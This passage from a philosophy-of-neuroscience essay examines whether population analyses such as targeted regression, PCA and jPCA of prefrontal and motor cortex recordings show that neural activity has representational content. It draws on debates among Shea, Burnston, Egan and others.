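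Each component has its own content, and the causal links between them follow the steps of a subtraction. Subtracting r from t would make no sense if r were a second, cruder measure of distance, even though r does correlate with the distance to the source as long as the source stays put. We would also lose the explanation of how the machine finds the source from any starting point. Shea therefore expects a good explanation to give different contents to different stages of processing.

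He applies the same scheme to the monkeys that judged colour or motion. One vehicle stands for the rule, which determines whether colour or motion will earn the reward. Another varies along two dimensions, one for the majority colour of the dots and one for their direction. Processing combines the two to produce a third vehicle, which directs the eyes to the left or right. Only the dimension relevant to the current rule affects this third vehicle. The monkeys learned the task for juice, so getting juice is the task function. The contents are the conditions that most directly explain how the monkeys get it, such as "most of the dots are red". Activity in the monkeys' sensory cells correlates with the same states, but it helps to explain how they get juice only because it correlates with the dots.

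Shea considers two other descriptions. The first combines the rule and the dots in a single vehicle, which he thinks would hide how the processing uses the rule to select a feature. In the second, the population represents only the feature in use, which would leave out what the same states do when the rule changes.

### Dividing up the population

Burnston calls this kind of view "algorithmic homuncularism". It holds that each content in the algorithm has its own physical part, and that each step of the algorithm corresponds to a causal interaction between those parts. He argues that both claims are false of the prefrontal population, because nothing favors one way of dividing it into parts over another. One could equally well count one input vehicle with two dimensions, two input vehicles, or a single vehicle with three dimensions, the third being the rule.

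His first reason is that, because of mixed selectivity, no cell or group of cells belongs to just one task variable. His second is that the researchers described every state of the population using axes derived from the whole population, so one can tell the variables apart only at that level.

The argument depends on the first reason, which is an empirical finding, because the second would hold for any population. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 respond only to motion and neurons 3 and 4 only to colour, all equally strongly. The same regression would return a motion axis along (1, 1, 0, 0) and a colour axis along (0, 0, 1, 1). Although the analysis used all four neurons, the weights show that the population divides into two separate groups.

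Shea also may not need separate groups of cells. His input vehicle is already a pattern across a network, and that pattern varies along two dimensions. If a direction in state space can be a vehicle, mixed selectivity is no objection to his account, and the dispute is about how many vehicles there are and whether they come in stages.

Burnston points out that every location in the space has a position on every task axis. He infers that the population carries all the contents throughout the trial, so there is never a stage when it carries the input but not yet the choice. But the activity has a coordinate on the motion axis even before the dots appear, so the same reasoning would imply that the population represents motion when there is none to represent. The reasoning would also apply to any other axis one could draw through the space.

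A better argument for his conclusion comes from rewriting the equations. Take again the two-coordinate model of the line attractor, with dc/dt = km and dm/dt = −m. Evidence seems to pass gradually from one vehicle, m, to another, c. Now describe the same system using m and u = c + km. Then

du/dt = km − km = 0.

With k = 1, a pulse that puts the system at c = 0.5 and m = 1 immediately sets u to 1.5, where it stays. The first description has two stages, and c takes time to climb from 0.5 to 1.5. In the second, the outcome is settled at once and nothing passes from one vehicle to the other. Both describe the same activity, which alone gives no reason to prefer either.

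The rest of the brain might determine how to divide the system. If the cells that move the eyes respond to c, an animal forced to answer early will act on a value near 0.5, and the gradual transfer matters. If they respond to u, the animal will act on 1.5 however early it answers. So the question has an answer in principle, but finding it requires knowing what later cells respond to, which recordings from one area do not show. Shea needs the same information to defend his own division.

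A defender of Shea could instead treat the whole prefrontal population as one step in a larger algorithm, with other brain areas performing the other steps. Burnston replies that this would leave much of the interesting work outside the algorithm. He adds that mixed selectivity is widespread in perceptual and subcortical areas too, so there is no reason to expect a cleaner division between areas. The second reply seems too quick, because the motion cells that Salzman, Britten and Newsome stimulated in the middle temporal area look very much like a distinct part with a distinct content, whatever else they respond to.

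### Value and choice in orbitofrontal cortex

Burnston's second example is the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes that is involved in choosing between rewards. Some cells there respond to the identity or value of the options, and others to *chosen value*, the value of whichever option the animal picks. In a natural model, influenced by economics, one group of cells assigns values to the options and another compares them and produces the chosen value. Padoa-Schioppa and Conen set out a model of this kind in 2017. It would fit Shea's view well, since each quantity has its own cells and its own stage.

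Hunt and colleagues tested part of this picture in 2015. Monkeys chose between two options, each with a value and a cost, such as a delay before the reward. The researchers recorded single cells and local field potentials, which reflect the summed electrical activity of many cells near an electrode. They applied PCA mainly to the field potentials. The first component followed the size of the signal and the second its rate of change, so a high weight on the second meant that activity ramped up quickly.

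A short calculation shows why such a pair of components is unsurprising. Let f(t) be the average signal. Suppose that on one trial it is scaled by a factor a and arrives early by a small amount d. Then

a f(t + d) ≈ a f(t) + a d f′(t).

The trials therefore differ mainly in how much of the average signal and its slope they contain. Any signal that varies in both size and timing will tend to produce components like these, whether or not the animal is making a choice.

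On high-value trials the monkeys responded faster, the field potential ramped up faster, and the second component had a higher weight. Hunt and colleagues then added this weight to the regression for single cells, and chosen value no longer explained anything more about the cells' responses. They concluded that the chosen-value signal is a by-product of activity ramping up faster when the value is high. The values of the particular options still helped explain the responses when either component's weight was added.

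The regression does not support so strong a conclusion. Suppose chosen value v speeds up the ramp, so that the weight is w = v + e, where e is unrelated noise, and suppose a cell's rate is w plus more noise. Regressing the rate on v alone gives a slope of 1. Regressing it on v and w together gives v a slope of 0, even though value affects the cell through the ramp. An anonymous reviewer raised a version of this objection with Burnston, suggesting that the cells might track chosen value through the population's dynamics. He answers that tracking would not be enough for algorithmic homuncularism, which requires chosen value to have its own causal role at its own stage. This is a fair defense of his argument against Shea, but it leaves open whether the cells represent chosen value.

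The study is still a useful example of how a projection can count against a claim about representation. A label that had looked good in an ordinary regression added nothing once the researchers included a component they had found without using the label.

In 2016, Rich and Wallis taught monkeys the rewards that went with four pictures, then showed two of the pictures on each trial and let the animal choose by looking at one. They used linear discriminant analysis, a supervised method, to decode which picture's value the neural population reflected at each moment. The decoded value switched back and forth between those of the two pictures on the screen. According to Burnston, it never matched the value of either unavailable picture. There were more switches when the two values were close and when the animal was slower to choose. Rich and Wallis suggest that the switching reflected the animal's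 deliberation.

This is better evidence than an orderly plot because the fitting did not guarantee the result. If the switches were only decoder noise, the decoder would sometimes have selected the absent pictures. The link with reaction time is harder to interpret, since a slow decision leaves more time for switches even if switching does not cause the delay.

Burnston takes the alternation to show that the comparison happens dynamically, right up to the choice, rather than at a dedicated stage. The alternation counts against the simple economic model, but it also seems to conflict with his claim that contents have no separate times, because the population seems to carry one option's value and then the other's. Considering one option, then the other, and repeating until one wins is an algorithm with stages, and Shea could adopt it.

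Burnston still accepts a looser relation, which he calls algorithmic coherence. Activity can correlate with the quantities in an algorithm, at many points and in many cells, without there being a separate part for each quantity.

### Distinct effects that fulfil a task function

In place of separate parts, Burnston proposes two conditions. A neural system has distinct vehicles for several contents if

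1. variation in each of those contents has a distinct effect on the dynamics of the system, and
2. those distinct effects result in the fulfilment of a task function.

The vehicles may use exactly the same cells. In the prefrontal experiment, motion shifts the activity in one direction and colour shifts it in another. The rule determines whether motion or colour moves the activity towards a choice, and the end points correspond to the two choices. On this view, motion, colour and rule each have a vehicle, although no neuron is dedicated to any one of them.

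The proposal fits a wider movement in neuroscience. An older style of explanation treats cognition as an elaborate reflex and traces signals from neuron to neuron along particular connections. The newer style explains behaviour by the population's movement through its state space, and uses the wiring only to explain the shape of that space. Some findings do seem to need the newer style. Rigotti and colleagues reported in 2013 that when monkeys had to remember a sequence of two pictures, their prefrontal activity had fewer dimensions on trials where they made mistakes. This dimensionality is a property of the population that a single neuron's firing rate doesn't have. The difference between correct and error trials vanished when the analysis left out the cells' nonlinear mixed selectivity.

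In *Computation with Neural Manifolds* (2022), David Barack makes a more limited claim for the same kind of result. He argues that manifolds provide evidence about which computations neurons perform and how those computations turn inputs into outputs. In the abstract for his live-streamed talk on the paper, he describes one possible interpretation, on which manifolds constrain neural activity and thereby the computation. He is right to call manifolds evidence, because Soldado-Magraner and colleagues reproduced the same prefrontal trajectories with two different mechanisms, so the trajectories narrow down the computation without identifying it. Even knowing the computation would not establish the content, since a line attractor can keep a running total of any quantity.

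Burnston argues that the analyses are also enough to establish that the activity has content. His first reason is that the prefrontal population has a structural mapping to the task, because changes in the task variables produce systematic changes in its activity. His second is that the responses along the task axes come from the physical organisation of the system, and this organisation lets the animal do the task.

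A mapping of this kind is easy to find, so Shea counts a structural correspondence only if later processing is sensitive to the relations between the vehicles. Facchin goes further. He examines reports of neuronal activity at various scales of space and time and argues that none of them shows a structural representation.

Burnston also makes the conclusion conditional on the analyses describing how the population really functions. The vehicles he has in mind are tightly coupled to patterns in the environment, and perhaps completely determined by them. What they represent may be closely tied to action. He thinks one can accept all this and still doubt that the brain contains the determinate contents that philosophers express in sentences, such as the content of a belief.

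In a review of Shea's book, the neuroscientist John Krakauer argued that a system has representations only if it has some kind of internal model that it can run independently of current input, which would rule out such tightly coupled states. Shea replies that this confuses how we can tell that a system has representations with what makes it have them. We need general relativity to explain Mercury's orbit but not a cannonball's path, yet the structures it describes are present in both cases. Shea also distinguishes his notion from a thin one on which "representation" just means that someone can decode a variable. On his account, the system must compute with its internal states in order to perform a function.

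### What the recordings show and what the network supplies

The recordings give the first condition considerable support. Mante and colleagues set the colour and motion of the dots independently, so differences in average activity between the displays are effects of the displays, not just correlates of them. The condition could also have failed. The fitted axes might have explained nothing in the second half of the trials, the ignored feature might have left no trace, or colour might have moved the activity only along the choice axis. The last of these nearly happened in monkey F, which performed the task but, by the first condition, barely had a distinct vehicle for colour.

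The 2013 analysis did not test the choice of variables, because a regression returns axes only for the variables it includes. It therefore missed the signals for strength alone that Aoi and colleagues later found. Burnston acknowledges this dependence on the task. He writes that researchers presume the functionally relevant aspects of the state space are the ones that separate the task variables. He sees this as a reason to think that any claim about representation must refer to a task. It is also a reason not to treat the resulting axes as a complete list of what the population represents, because different variables would have given different axes.

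Choice does not fit the first condition well. No experimenter sets the animal's choice, and activity along the choice axis builds up before the eyes move. If that activity is related to the choice, it is presumably a cause of the choice, so it would be odd to look for the choice's effect on the activity. Shea has a separate category, directive content, for states whose role is to bring something about.

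The recordings don't establish the second condition. They show that the monkeys succeeded and that the displays affected the activity, but not that those effects on the activity produced the success. Burnston takes that link from the artificial network, where the activity drives the choice by construction. In the monkeys the link is a hypothesis, as he more or less acknowledges when he writes that the explanation holds "if Mante et al. are right".

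A task variable can have a distinct effect on activity along an axis even when that effect contributes little to the task. In one trained network, motion had such an effect on activity along a decoder's motion axis, but the network's choices hardly changed when Langdon and Engel pushed its activity along that axis.

Whether "the analyses" are sufficient therefore depends on what they include. Projections alone are not enough, since they can look just as good along an axis that the system hardly uses. If the analyses also include a causal model that is correct about the monkeys, the two conditions are met and the description in terms of representation is reasonable.

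Training raises a related difficulty. The leading stimulus component that Kobak and colleagues found existed before the monkeys had a task, so it could not have been serving that task's function then. On Burnston's conditions, training may have turned the component into a vehicle, or given it a new content, while its plot stayed nearly the same.

### Variables that always vary together

If the red dots were also slightly brighter than the green ones in every display, an axis fitted to colour would also be fitted to brightness. Burnston's conditions would not distinguish between the two, because colour would never vary without brightness and so would never have an effect of its own. He says he is mainly concerned with how to divide up the vehicles, not how to assign their contents, but a claim that the population represents *colour* requires doing both.

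The experimenter can separate colour from brightness by making some red dots dim and some green dots bright. If the activity then follows brightness, we know that the cells respond to brightness, but it still isn't obvious that they represent it, because the monkey earned its juice for judging colour.

Shea gives a principled answer in reply to the philosopher Frances Egan. A rat sets off from location L while a particular cell is firing, and it finds food. The reward reinforces the behaviour and the neural processing behind it. The cell's firing correlates with being at L, with being at a place that has a little black dot on the floor, and with seeing certain landmarks at certain angles. But setting off in that direction led to food because the rat was at L. The dot could help explain this only with the extra information that places with such a dot tend to be L. The content of the firing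 is therefore the location. By the same reasoning, the activity that follows brightness would represent colour, and it would misrepresent the new dim red dots.

In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025), Heemskerk argues instead that the content of a neural state should include only what the rest of the brain can decode from it. If a toad's brain can decode the presence of little black dots from a state but not the presence of flies, then the state does not represent flies, even though their presence may help the toad to feed. In the case of the coloured dots, this view would favour brightness.

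The two proposals differ over what representational content should explain. Shea wants it to explain why behaviour succeeds or fails, and in this case success depended on colour. Heemskerk wants it to explain how the system operates, and the later cells could use only brightness. More recordings would show which cases the two views disagree about, but not which view is right.

Egan argues that even if causal relations are objective, there are too many of them for the choice to be settled by nature or the data. Picking the "unmediated" one, she says, reflects the interests of whoever is explaining. Shea replies that whether something is a cause does not depend on an observer. For example, an object's volume may correlate with its mass, but it is the mass that tips the scales. He admits that some indeterminacy remains, since it may be unclear whether what feeds a frog is a fly or, more generally,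 a nutritious flying object. Similarly, the same state in the monkey experiment might mean that most of the dots are red, or that the moving surface in the middle of the screen is mostly red.

### Whether an experimental variable is content

In her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan combines realism about vehicles with pragmatism about content. On her view, a computational theory proper describes physical structures in the brain, the mathematical functions they compute, and their regular relations to things in the environment. Scientists add the claim that a structure represents edges or faces as a gloss, to show how the theory addresses the ability they set out to explain. The gloss is useful, even indispensable, but she thinks it does not describe a further fact about the brain.

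Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object that the two halves of this position, realism about vehicles and pragmatism about content, do not fit together. Nothing marks a neural signal as a vehicle, so experimenters look for signals that correlate with some variable, such as a stimulus feature, and provisionally take them to represent it. They then revise the vehicle, the content and the supposed function together. They may start with a cell's firing rate and end up with the timing of its spikes, or with a whole population. Mace and Roskies argue that if content does this much to determine which vehicles scientists recognise, it belongs in the theory. They suspect that Egan will have to be a realist about both or a pragmatist about both.

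The objection fits targeted dimensionality reduction fairly well, because without the motion variable nobody would have had a reason to pick the motion axis from the infinitely many other directions.

In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan accepts that researchers need such variables, and that the relation between vehicle and variable is an essential part of the theory. But she insists that the variables are "objective determinants of content, not content itself". She and the realists disagree about whether those determinants fix the content completely or whether the theorist's goals have to fill a gap. In her view, a provisional content can serve as a placeholder while researchers work out the mechanism, but helping them discover a vehicle does not make it an essential property of that vehicle. She also wants theories to hold in environments where the original description would not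 apply.

Egan seems to be right about discovery. Once researchers have found the motion axis, it is a list of weights. Someone who had never heard of the experiment could use those weights to compute the same projection and test whether it predicts later activity. Researchers needed the label only to find the axis. But this defence also weakens Burnston's case, because it means that a good label for an axis records how someone found it. The fitting procedure cannot show whether the axis also has the content that the label names.

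The experimenters' interests can influence how a scientist describes the finished results, which is the kind of pragmatism Egan has in mind. But those interests also determined which responses earned the monkeys juice. The rewards became part of the animals' history and would have shaped their brains however anyone later described the activity. A realist like Shea can therefore admit that the laboratory task was arbitrary and still hold that it gave the activity a definite content.

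Realists about vehicles also have to explain when two patterns of activity count as the same vehicle. In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace writes that Burnston, Shea, Egan and other philosophers have yet to do so.

Heemskerk tries to meet Egan's challenge on Egan's own terms, with a case in which scientists tell two kinds of vehicle apart by content alone. The case comes from Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face-selective cells in macaques. They marked landmarks on 200 photographs of faces and applied PCA to the faces, not the neurons. This let them describe each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as the texture and hue of the skin. They found that a cell's response depends on the dot product of those numbers with a direction characteristic of the cell. In effect, each cell computes a projection, so changing a face in a direction perpendicular to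 the cell's own leaves the response the same.

Cells in two face-selective areas use this scheme. The directions lie mostly along the shape dimensions in one area and mostly along the appearance dimensions in the other. Heemskerk argues that the mathematical function is the same in both, so what distinguishes the cells is their content. Egan can reply that her theory proper already includes regular relations between internal states and the environment, such as a relation to shape. The example shows that explanations of face recognition must refer to shape and appearance, but it is less clear that they must also describe the cells as representing these properties.

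Heemskerk's restriction on decoding is more useful for judging projections, because it counts only the information that the brain can extract, rather than everything an experimenter can. He cites a 2018 finding by Grootswagers and colleagues that only some of the information they could decode from brain activity was statistically related to behaviour. Chang and Tsao could use the activity of about 200 cells to reconstruct the faces that the monkeys saw, which shows that a linear readout would work. Heemskerk acknowledges that researchers still need to test whether the monkey's brain uses one.

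## Rotating activity in motor cortex during reaching

In *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012), Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues used a projection to argue against describing neurons in terms of representation. They studied motor cortex, which helps to plan and drive movement, and found that as a monkey reaches for a target, the population activity briefly rotates in state space, in the same direction wherever the hand is going. They took this as evidence that the neurons generate movement through their own dynamics, and hoped it would move the field beyond arguing about what single neurons represent. Critics have replied that smooth data, cells that fire in a fixed order and signals from the moving arm can also produce rotations.

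### Two equations for motor cortex

From the 1980s on, experimenters found cells in motor cortex whose firing followed the direction or speed of the hand, its path, or the posture of the arm. The review *From Parametric Representation to Dynamical System* (2022) credits this work with fostering brain–machine interfaces, but notes that it cannot explain the complicated, changing patterns that many of the cells show. On this older view, the firing rate of neuron n is a function of the movement's parameters:

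rₙ(t) = fₙ(direction, speed, position, …).

The dynamical view puts the rates of all the neurons into one vector r and describes how it changes:

dr/dt = f(r) + u(t),

where u is input from outside. The current activity largely determines what comes next, much as a pendulum's position and velocity determine its next position. A neuron's rate may still correlate with the speed of the hand, but only incidentally.

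Churchland and colleagues trained four monkeys to reach for targets on a screen. Two made straight reaches, fast or slow depending on the target's colour, and the other two also made curved reaches around barriers. Each monkey saw the target and then waited for a cue to move, which let the researchers separate preparatory activity from activity during the movement. Each of the nine data sets included 27 to 108 kinds of reach, and they averaged each neuron's firing across trials of the same kind.

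PCA ignores the order in which activity visits the points of state space, so it doesn't look for rotation. Churchland and colleagues kept the first six principal components and used a new method, jPCA, to find the plane within them where activity rotates most. The method fits the equation

dx/dt = Mx,

where x holds the six coordinates and M is skew-symmetric, meaning that the entry in row i and column j is minus the entry in row j and column i. With two coordinates this gives

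dx₁/dt = −ωx₂,  dx₂/dt = ωx₁.

If dx₁/dt = −ωx₂ and dx₂/dt = ωx₁, a point at (1, 0) moves round to (0, 1), turning at ω radians per second. Its distance from the centre stays constant because x₁(−ωx₂) + x₂(ωx₁) = 0. For six coordinates, a skew-symmetric matrix has 15 free numbers and can describe rotations in up to three planes. An unrestricted matrix has 36 and can also describe stretching and shrinking. If the skew-symmetric matrix fits the data almost as well as the unrestricted one, rotation dominates whatever linear dynamics the data contain.

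Population activity in motor cortex rotated during reaching. The plane that best captured this rotation accounted for 28% of the variance on average, about as much as the second and third principal components together. Two or three planes with different rotation frequencies accounted for 50–70%. Preparatory activity set the starting point of each rotation, and the rest of the path followed from it fairly predictably. Single neurons showed no such order, since a cell's preferred reaches during preparation did almost nothing to predict its preferred reaches during movement.

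### From rotation to an "engine of movement"

For comparison, the researchers simulated one population of neurons tuned to the hand's velocity and another that responded to a weighted sum of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. Activity did not rotate consistently in either population, or in the recordings from the monkeys' muscles. A rotation needs two patterns of activity about a quarter of a cycle apart, and these populations had no such pair.

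Rotating activity in motor cortex could supply the commands to the muscles. Churchland and colleagues added a fast and a slow rotation, at 2.8 and 0.3 cycles per second in one data set, and adjusted the strength and phase of each for every reach. The sum matched the activity of a shoulder muscle with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. A good match is not very surprising with four adjustable numbers per reach, and it doesn't show that the commands actually come from rotations.

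The same model made the riskier prediction that rotations would differ in size but not in frequency between fast and slow reaches, although one would expect faster reaches to go with faster rotations. In the two monkeys that made both fast and slow reaches, the rotations were larger for the fast ones and, if anything, slightly slower. The rates were 8.8 radians per second for fast reaches and 9.8 for slow ones in monkey A, and 12.2 and 13.5 in monkey B. At these rates, the activity turns through about 100° to 155° in the 200 milliseconds that the plots cover.

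Churchland and colleagues concluded that one can probably understand motor cortex as "an engine of movement that uses lawful dynamics". Eleven years later, in The Transmitter's *How to teach this paper*, Churchland said the idea appealed to him because it "made sense of a bunch of diverse facts", including the confusing responses of single neurons.

These findings are evidence against the claim that each neuron's firing rate is a fixed function of a few movement parameters. They are less relevant to whether the population represents anything. On the dynamical account, the population's state at the end of preparation determines which reach follows. This state seems to have what Shea calls directive content, which belongs to states whose role is to bring something about. The state could also be wrong, if the one that produces a leftward reach arose when the target was on the right. This could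 happen even if no single neuron were tuned to "left".

### Oscillations from smooth data

The simplest worry about the rotations is that PCA itself may produce them. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) showed that PCA returns wave-shaped components from data that contain no oscillation, provided the data are smooth or consist of the same brief signal shifted in time. A commentary, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), compares this with an older finding that PCA of ordinary images returns the waves used in Fourier analysis.

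An example with four moments in time shows why. Suppose a population's activity has a variance of 4 at each moment, a covariance of 2 between neighbouring moments, and a covariance of 1 between moments two steps apart. To keep the algebra short, let the fourth moment also neighbour the first. The covariance matrix then has the rows (4, 2, 1, 2), (2, 4, 2, 1), (1, 2, 4, 2) and (2, 1, 2, 4).

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 0, −1, 0) or (0, 1, 0, −1) gives the same vector three times as long, so both are eigenvectors. They are also a cosine and a sine, sampled four times per cycle. Plotting one against the other gives the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which go once around a circle. The only eigenvector with a larger eigenvalue is the constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1). After we remove it, the two eigenvectors that form the circle account for six sevenths of the remaining variance, although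 we assumed only that activity resembles itself from one moment to the next.

Smoothness is a good reason to expect curved paths, but it doesn't explain why the paths for 108 different reaches all turn the same way, which was the more important part of the 2012 result.

### Neurons that fire in a fixed order

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, proposed an explanation for why the rotations share a direction. If one neuron's firing rate follows a sine wave and another's follows a cosine, plotting one rate against the other traces a circle, in the same direction on every reach as long as the same neuron leads. They sorted 218 units from one of Churchland's monkeys by the time of their average peak and found roughly the same order across the 108 kinds of reach.

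They then simulated neurons whose activity was unrelated to movement. Each neuron fired one burst, a millisecond after the neuron before it, and the size of the burst varied at random between conditions. jPCA returned only noise until they made the whole sequence start later in some conditions than in others, and then it returned circles. When all the neurons fired at once, it returned no circles even with such delays.

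The noise in the first simulation partly supports the original analysis. Before fitting, jPCA subtracts each neuron's average over all conditions, which removes whatever every reach has in common. The sequence must therefore differ between reaches in some way, such as its timing, to produce the 2012 plots. When Lebedev and colleagues turned off the subtraction, the simulated sequence produced circles even without delays. They regard the subtraction as arbitrary because the equation is supposed to describe the neurons' actual rates.

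There is a justification for it if the dynamics are linear. Suppose every reach follows dx/dt = Mx + b(t), where b is an input common to all of them, such as the effect of the cue to move. The average over reaches, x̄, follows the same equation. Subtracting one from the other gives

d(x − x̄)/dt = M(x − x̄).

The common input cancels, and the remainder depends only on M. This fails if the dynamics are nonlinear or the inputs differ between reaches.

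Lebedev and colleagues also used regression to find weighted sums of the recorded neurons that traced a circle or a figure of eight. This worked for both shapes, even on reaches left out of the fitting, although motor cortex is not thought to compute with figures of eight. But the regression was less constrained than jPCA. It could give any weight to each of the 218 units and did not have to capture much of their variance, while jPCA could only choose a plane within the six largest components.

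The more lasting objection is that neurons can fire in sequence for many reasons: one may drive the next, they may receive a common signal at different delays, or they may belong to different stages of processing. Lebedev and colleagues point out that jPCA would find rotations even in data pooled from several monkeys, although neurons in different monkeys cannot affect one another. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (2024) attributes the rotations to waves of activity that travel through the population. It also lists studies that applied jPCA to visual, auditory and prefrontal cortex, so the method alone does not test whether the activity generates movement.

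A firing order is also compatible with the representational view. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, simulated neurons tuned to movement direction, made them fire in a consistent order, and obtained rotations. They still favoured the dynamical account of the real recordings.

### What surrogate data hold fixed

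*Structure in neural population recordings* (Elsayed and Cunningham, 2017) introduces a way to estimate how much rotation to expect from ordinary features of the data. The method treats a recording as a three-dimensional array, indexed by neuron, time and condition, and calculates a covariance matrix for each dimension. The first matrix shows which neurons rise and fall together. The second shows how similar the activity is at different moments, and so how smooth it is. The third shows which conditions evoke similar activity, which reflects the neurons' tuning.

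Many probability distributions would produce these covariances. Elsayed and Cunningham choose the one with the greatest entropy, which adds as little further structure as possible, and draw artificial recordings, called surrogates, from it. They repeat the whole analysis on each surrogate, including the search for the best plane. Fewer than one in a thousand surrogates fit a rotation as well as the motor cortex data did, so smoothness, tuning and correlated firing are probably not enough to explain the fit. Aoi and colleagues used the same kind of surrogates when they looked for rotation in prefrontal cortex.

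Data can pass this test because neurons fire in a consistent order, since the three covariances do not fix which neurons lead and which follow. For example, if the rates of two neurons are waves of the same frequency, with neuron 2 always a quarter of a cycle behind neuron 1, the rates are uncorrelated over a full cycle. Surrogate data would keep the smoothness and the lack of correlation, but neuron 2 could lead in some conditions and follow in others, so the paths would not all turn the same way. The real pair would therefore pass the test whether neuron 1 drives neuron 2 or both receive the same signal at different delays. The test addresses Shinn's concern about smoothness but not Lebedev's about firing order.

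### Rotations without recurrent connections

In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021), Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues tested whether rotations require neurons that drive one another. They trained an artificial network to control a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. The network received joint angles, joint velocities and muscle activity after a 50-millisecond delay. It had to bring the hand back after a push in one task and reach for a target in another.

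In the first task, a purely rotational model explained 55% of the variance in how the network's activity changed. The median for the surrogates was 27%, so simple features of the data could account for about half of the fit. The researchers then removed all the recurrent connections and trained the network again. Its activity could now change only when its inputs changed, yet it still learned both tasks and its activity still rotated. The rotational model explained 43% of the variance in the first task and 46% in the second, significantly more than in the surrogates. However, a model with an unrestricted matrix fitted these networks no better than it fitted their surrogates.

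The rotations came from the arm's movement. On a plot with a joint's angle on the horizontal axis and its velocity on the vertical axis, the point moves right in the upper half, where velocity is positive and the angle is increasing, and left in the lower half, so it travels clockwise. A movement in the opposite direction changes the sign of both angle and velocity, which puts the path on the opposite side of the plot, but it still runs clockwise.

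A population would rotate the same way for opposite reaches if some of its cells followed joint angle and others followed joint velocity. Such cells would be standard examples of neurons tuned to movement parameters. The populations that Churchland and colleagues simulated in 2012 did not rotate because they lacked two patterns a quarter of a cycle apart, which angle and velocity can provide. Rotation is therefore evidence against those particular models, but poor evidence against tuning in general.

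Recordings from monkeys support the same conclusion. When a push displaced the animal's arm, the rotational model explained 41% of the variance in motor cortex and 49% in somatosensory and parietal areas, which process signals from the body. It also explained about half the variance in a somatosensory area when two monkeys reached for targets.

Sensory feedback can explain only part of the original result, because activity in motor cortex begins to change 100 to 150 milliseconds before the hand moves. Kalidindi and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from the movement can't cause this early activity. The 2012 plots cover the first 200 milliseconds after the activity begins to change, so most of what they show happened before the arm moved. Some internal process must produce that early activity, though it could involve other brain areas as well as motor cortex.

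Rotations also do not appear in every motor area or task. Other researchers did not find them in the supplementary motor area during reaching, or in the hand area of motor cortex when monkeys only grasped. When Kalidindi and colleagues trained their network to follow a target moving at constant speed, the rotational model explained only 13% of the variance. This was still significantly more than in the surrogates, so a significant result does not mean that rotation is prominent.

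Seely, Kaufman and colleagues (2016), in *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure*, defended the dynamical view without relying on rotations. If neurons respond linearly to a few external variables, every neuron's response is a mixture of the same few signals, so a few patterns across *neurons* describe the data. If activity instead follows fixed linear dynamics, r(t) = e^(Mt) r(0), from starting states that vary in only a few ways, the differences between reaches are mixtures of those few initial differences at every time and in every neuron. A few patterns across *conditions* then describe the data. When Seely and colleagues compared existing models with recordings from motor cortex, only the dynamical models had the same structure as the recordings. This is stronger evidence for dynamics than a circular path is. But an arm and a brain connected in a loop also form a dynamical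 system, so the result doesn't show that the dynamics belong to motor cortex alone.

### How many dimensions a task permits

Churchland and colleagues looked for rotations in only six dimensions, and other studies have also found that a handful of components captures most of a population's activity. It is tempting to treat the small number as a fact about the circuit. Gao and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, showed that the task can impose it. They measure dimensionality with the participation ratio,

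D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where the λs are the variances of the principal components. If k components have equal variance and the rest have none, D equals k. For the two neurons discussed earlier, whose components had variances of 9 and 1, D is 100/82, or about 1.2.

Gao and colleagues proved that D cannot exceed either the number of recorded neurons or a quantity they call neural task complexity. To calculate neural task complexity, they divide the range of each task parameter by the distance over which activity stays similar as that parameter changes, then multiply the results together and by a constant factor, which the following example leaves out.

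Suppose a reach lasts 600 milliseconds and the population's activity stays similar for about 150. The activity can then take on roughly four distinct patterns over the course of a reach. If it also stays similar for reaches within about 90° of each other, it can take on roughly four across the full circle of directions. An experimenter can therefore find at most about 4 × 4 = 16 dimensions, whether recording 100 neurons or a million. The same circuit might produce hundreds of dimensions while the animal climbs, grooms and eats, but the reaching task wouldn't reveal them.

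A low count is therefore informative only if it falls well below the limit. The limit itself depends on both the task and how the circuit works, because the distances over which activity stays similar are measured from the recordings.

Comparing tasks can help show whether patterns of activity in motor cortex are by-products of the task. *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors* (2018) reports that the main patterns of shared activity were well preserved across several wrist tasks and across reach-to-grasp tasks. It argues that by-products of a task would be unlikely to survive a change of task. That argument is reasonable, but tasks that use the same limb share constraints that could also preserve the patterns, and the study didn't test directly whether the patterns come from how the neurons are connected.

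### Describing activity and explaining the circuit

In *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, Humphries (2020) separates two ideas that researchers often conflate. The weak principle is that dimensionality reduction is a convenient way to make sense of complex recordings. The strong principle is that it reveals how circuits operate, because the brain computes with a few underlying signals carried jointly by many unreliable neurons. The weak principle is enough to justify plots of rotating activity in motor cortex, but the claim that motor cortex works by rotation assumes something like the strong principle.

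Humphries suggests comparing the two principles by recording more and more neurons from the same population and counting how many dimensions it takes to capture a fixed share of the variance. If the number levels off, the result is consistent with the strong principle, but if it keeps growing, the result is evidence against it.

In large recordings from mice, the number of dimensions has tended to keep growing as more neurons are recorded. Stringer and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 neurons in visual cortex while the animals saw 2,800 natural images. The variance of the components declined gradually, with no obvious cutoff, and the nth component had roughly 1/n times the variance of the first. If 2,800 components followed that pattern exactly, the first 40 would hold half the variance, but it would take about 500 to reach 80%. Manley and colleagues (2024) imaged up to a million neurons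 across the mouse cortex and counted only dimensions reliably shared between separate groups of neurons. The number rose with the size of the recording without levelling off. Even so, sixteen dimensions related to the animals' behaviour held half the variance.

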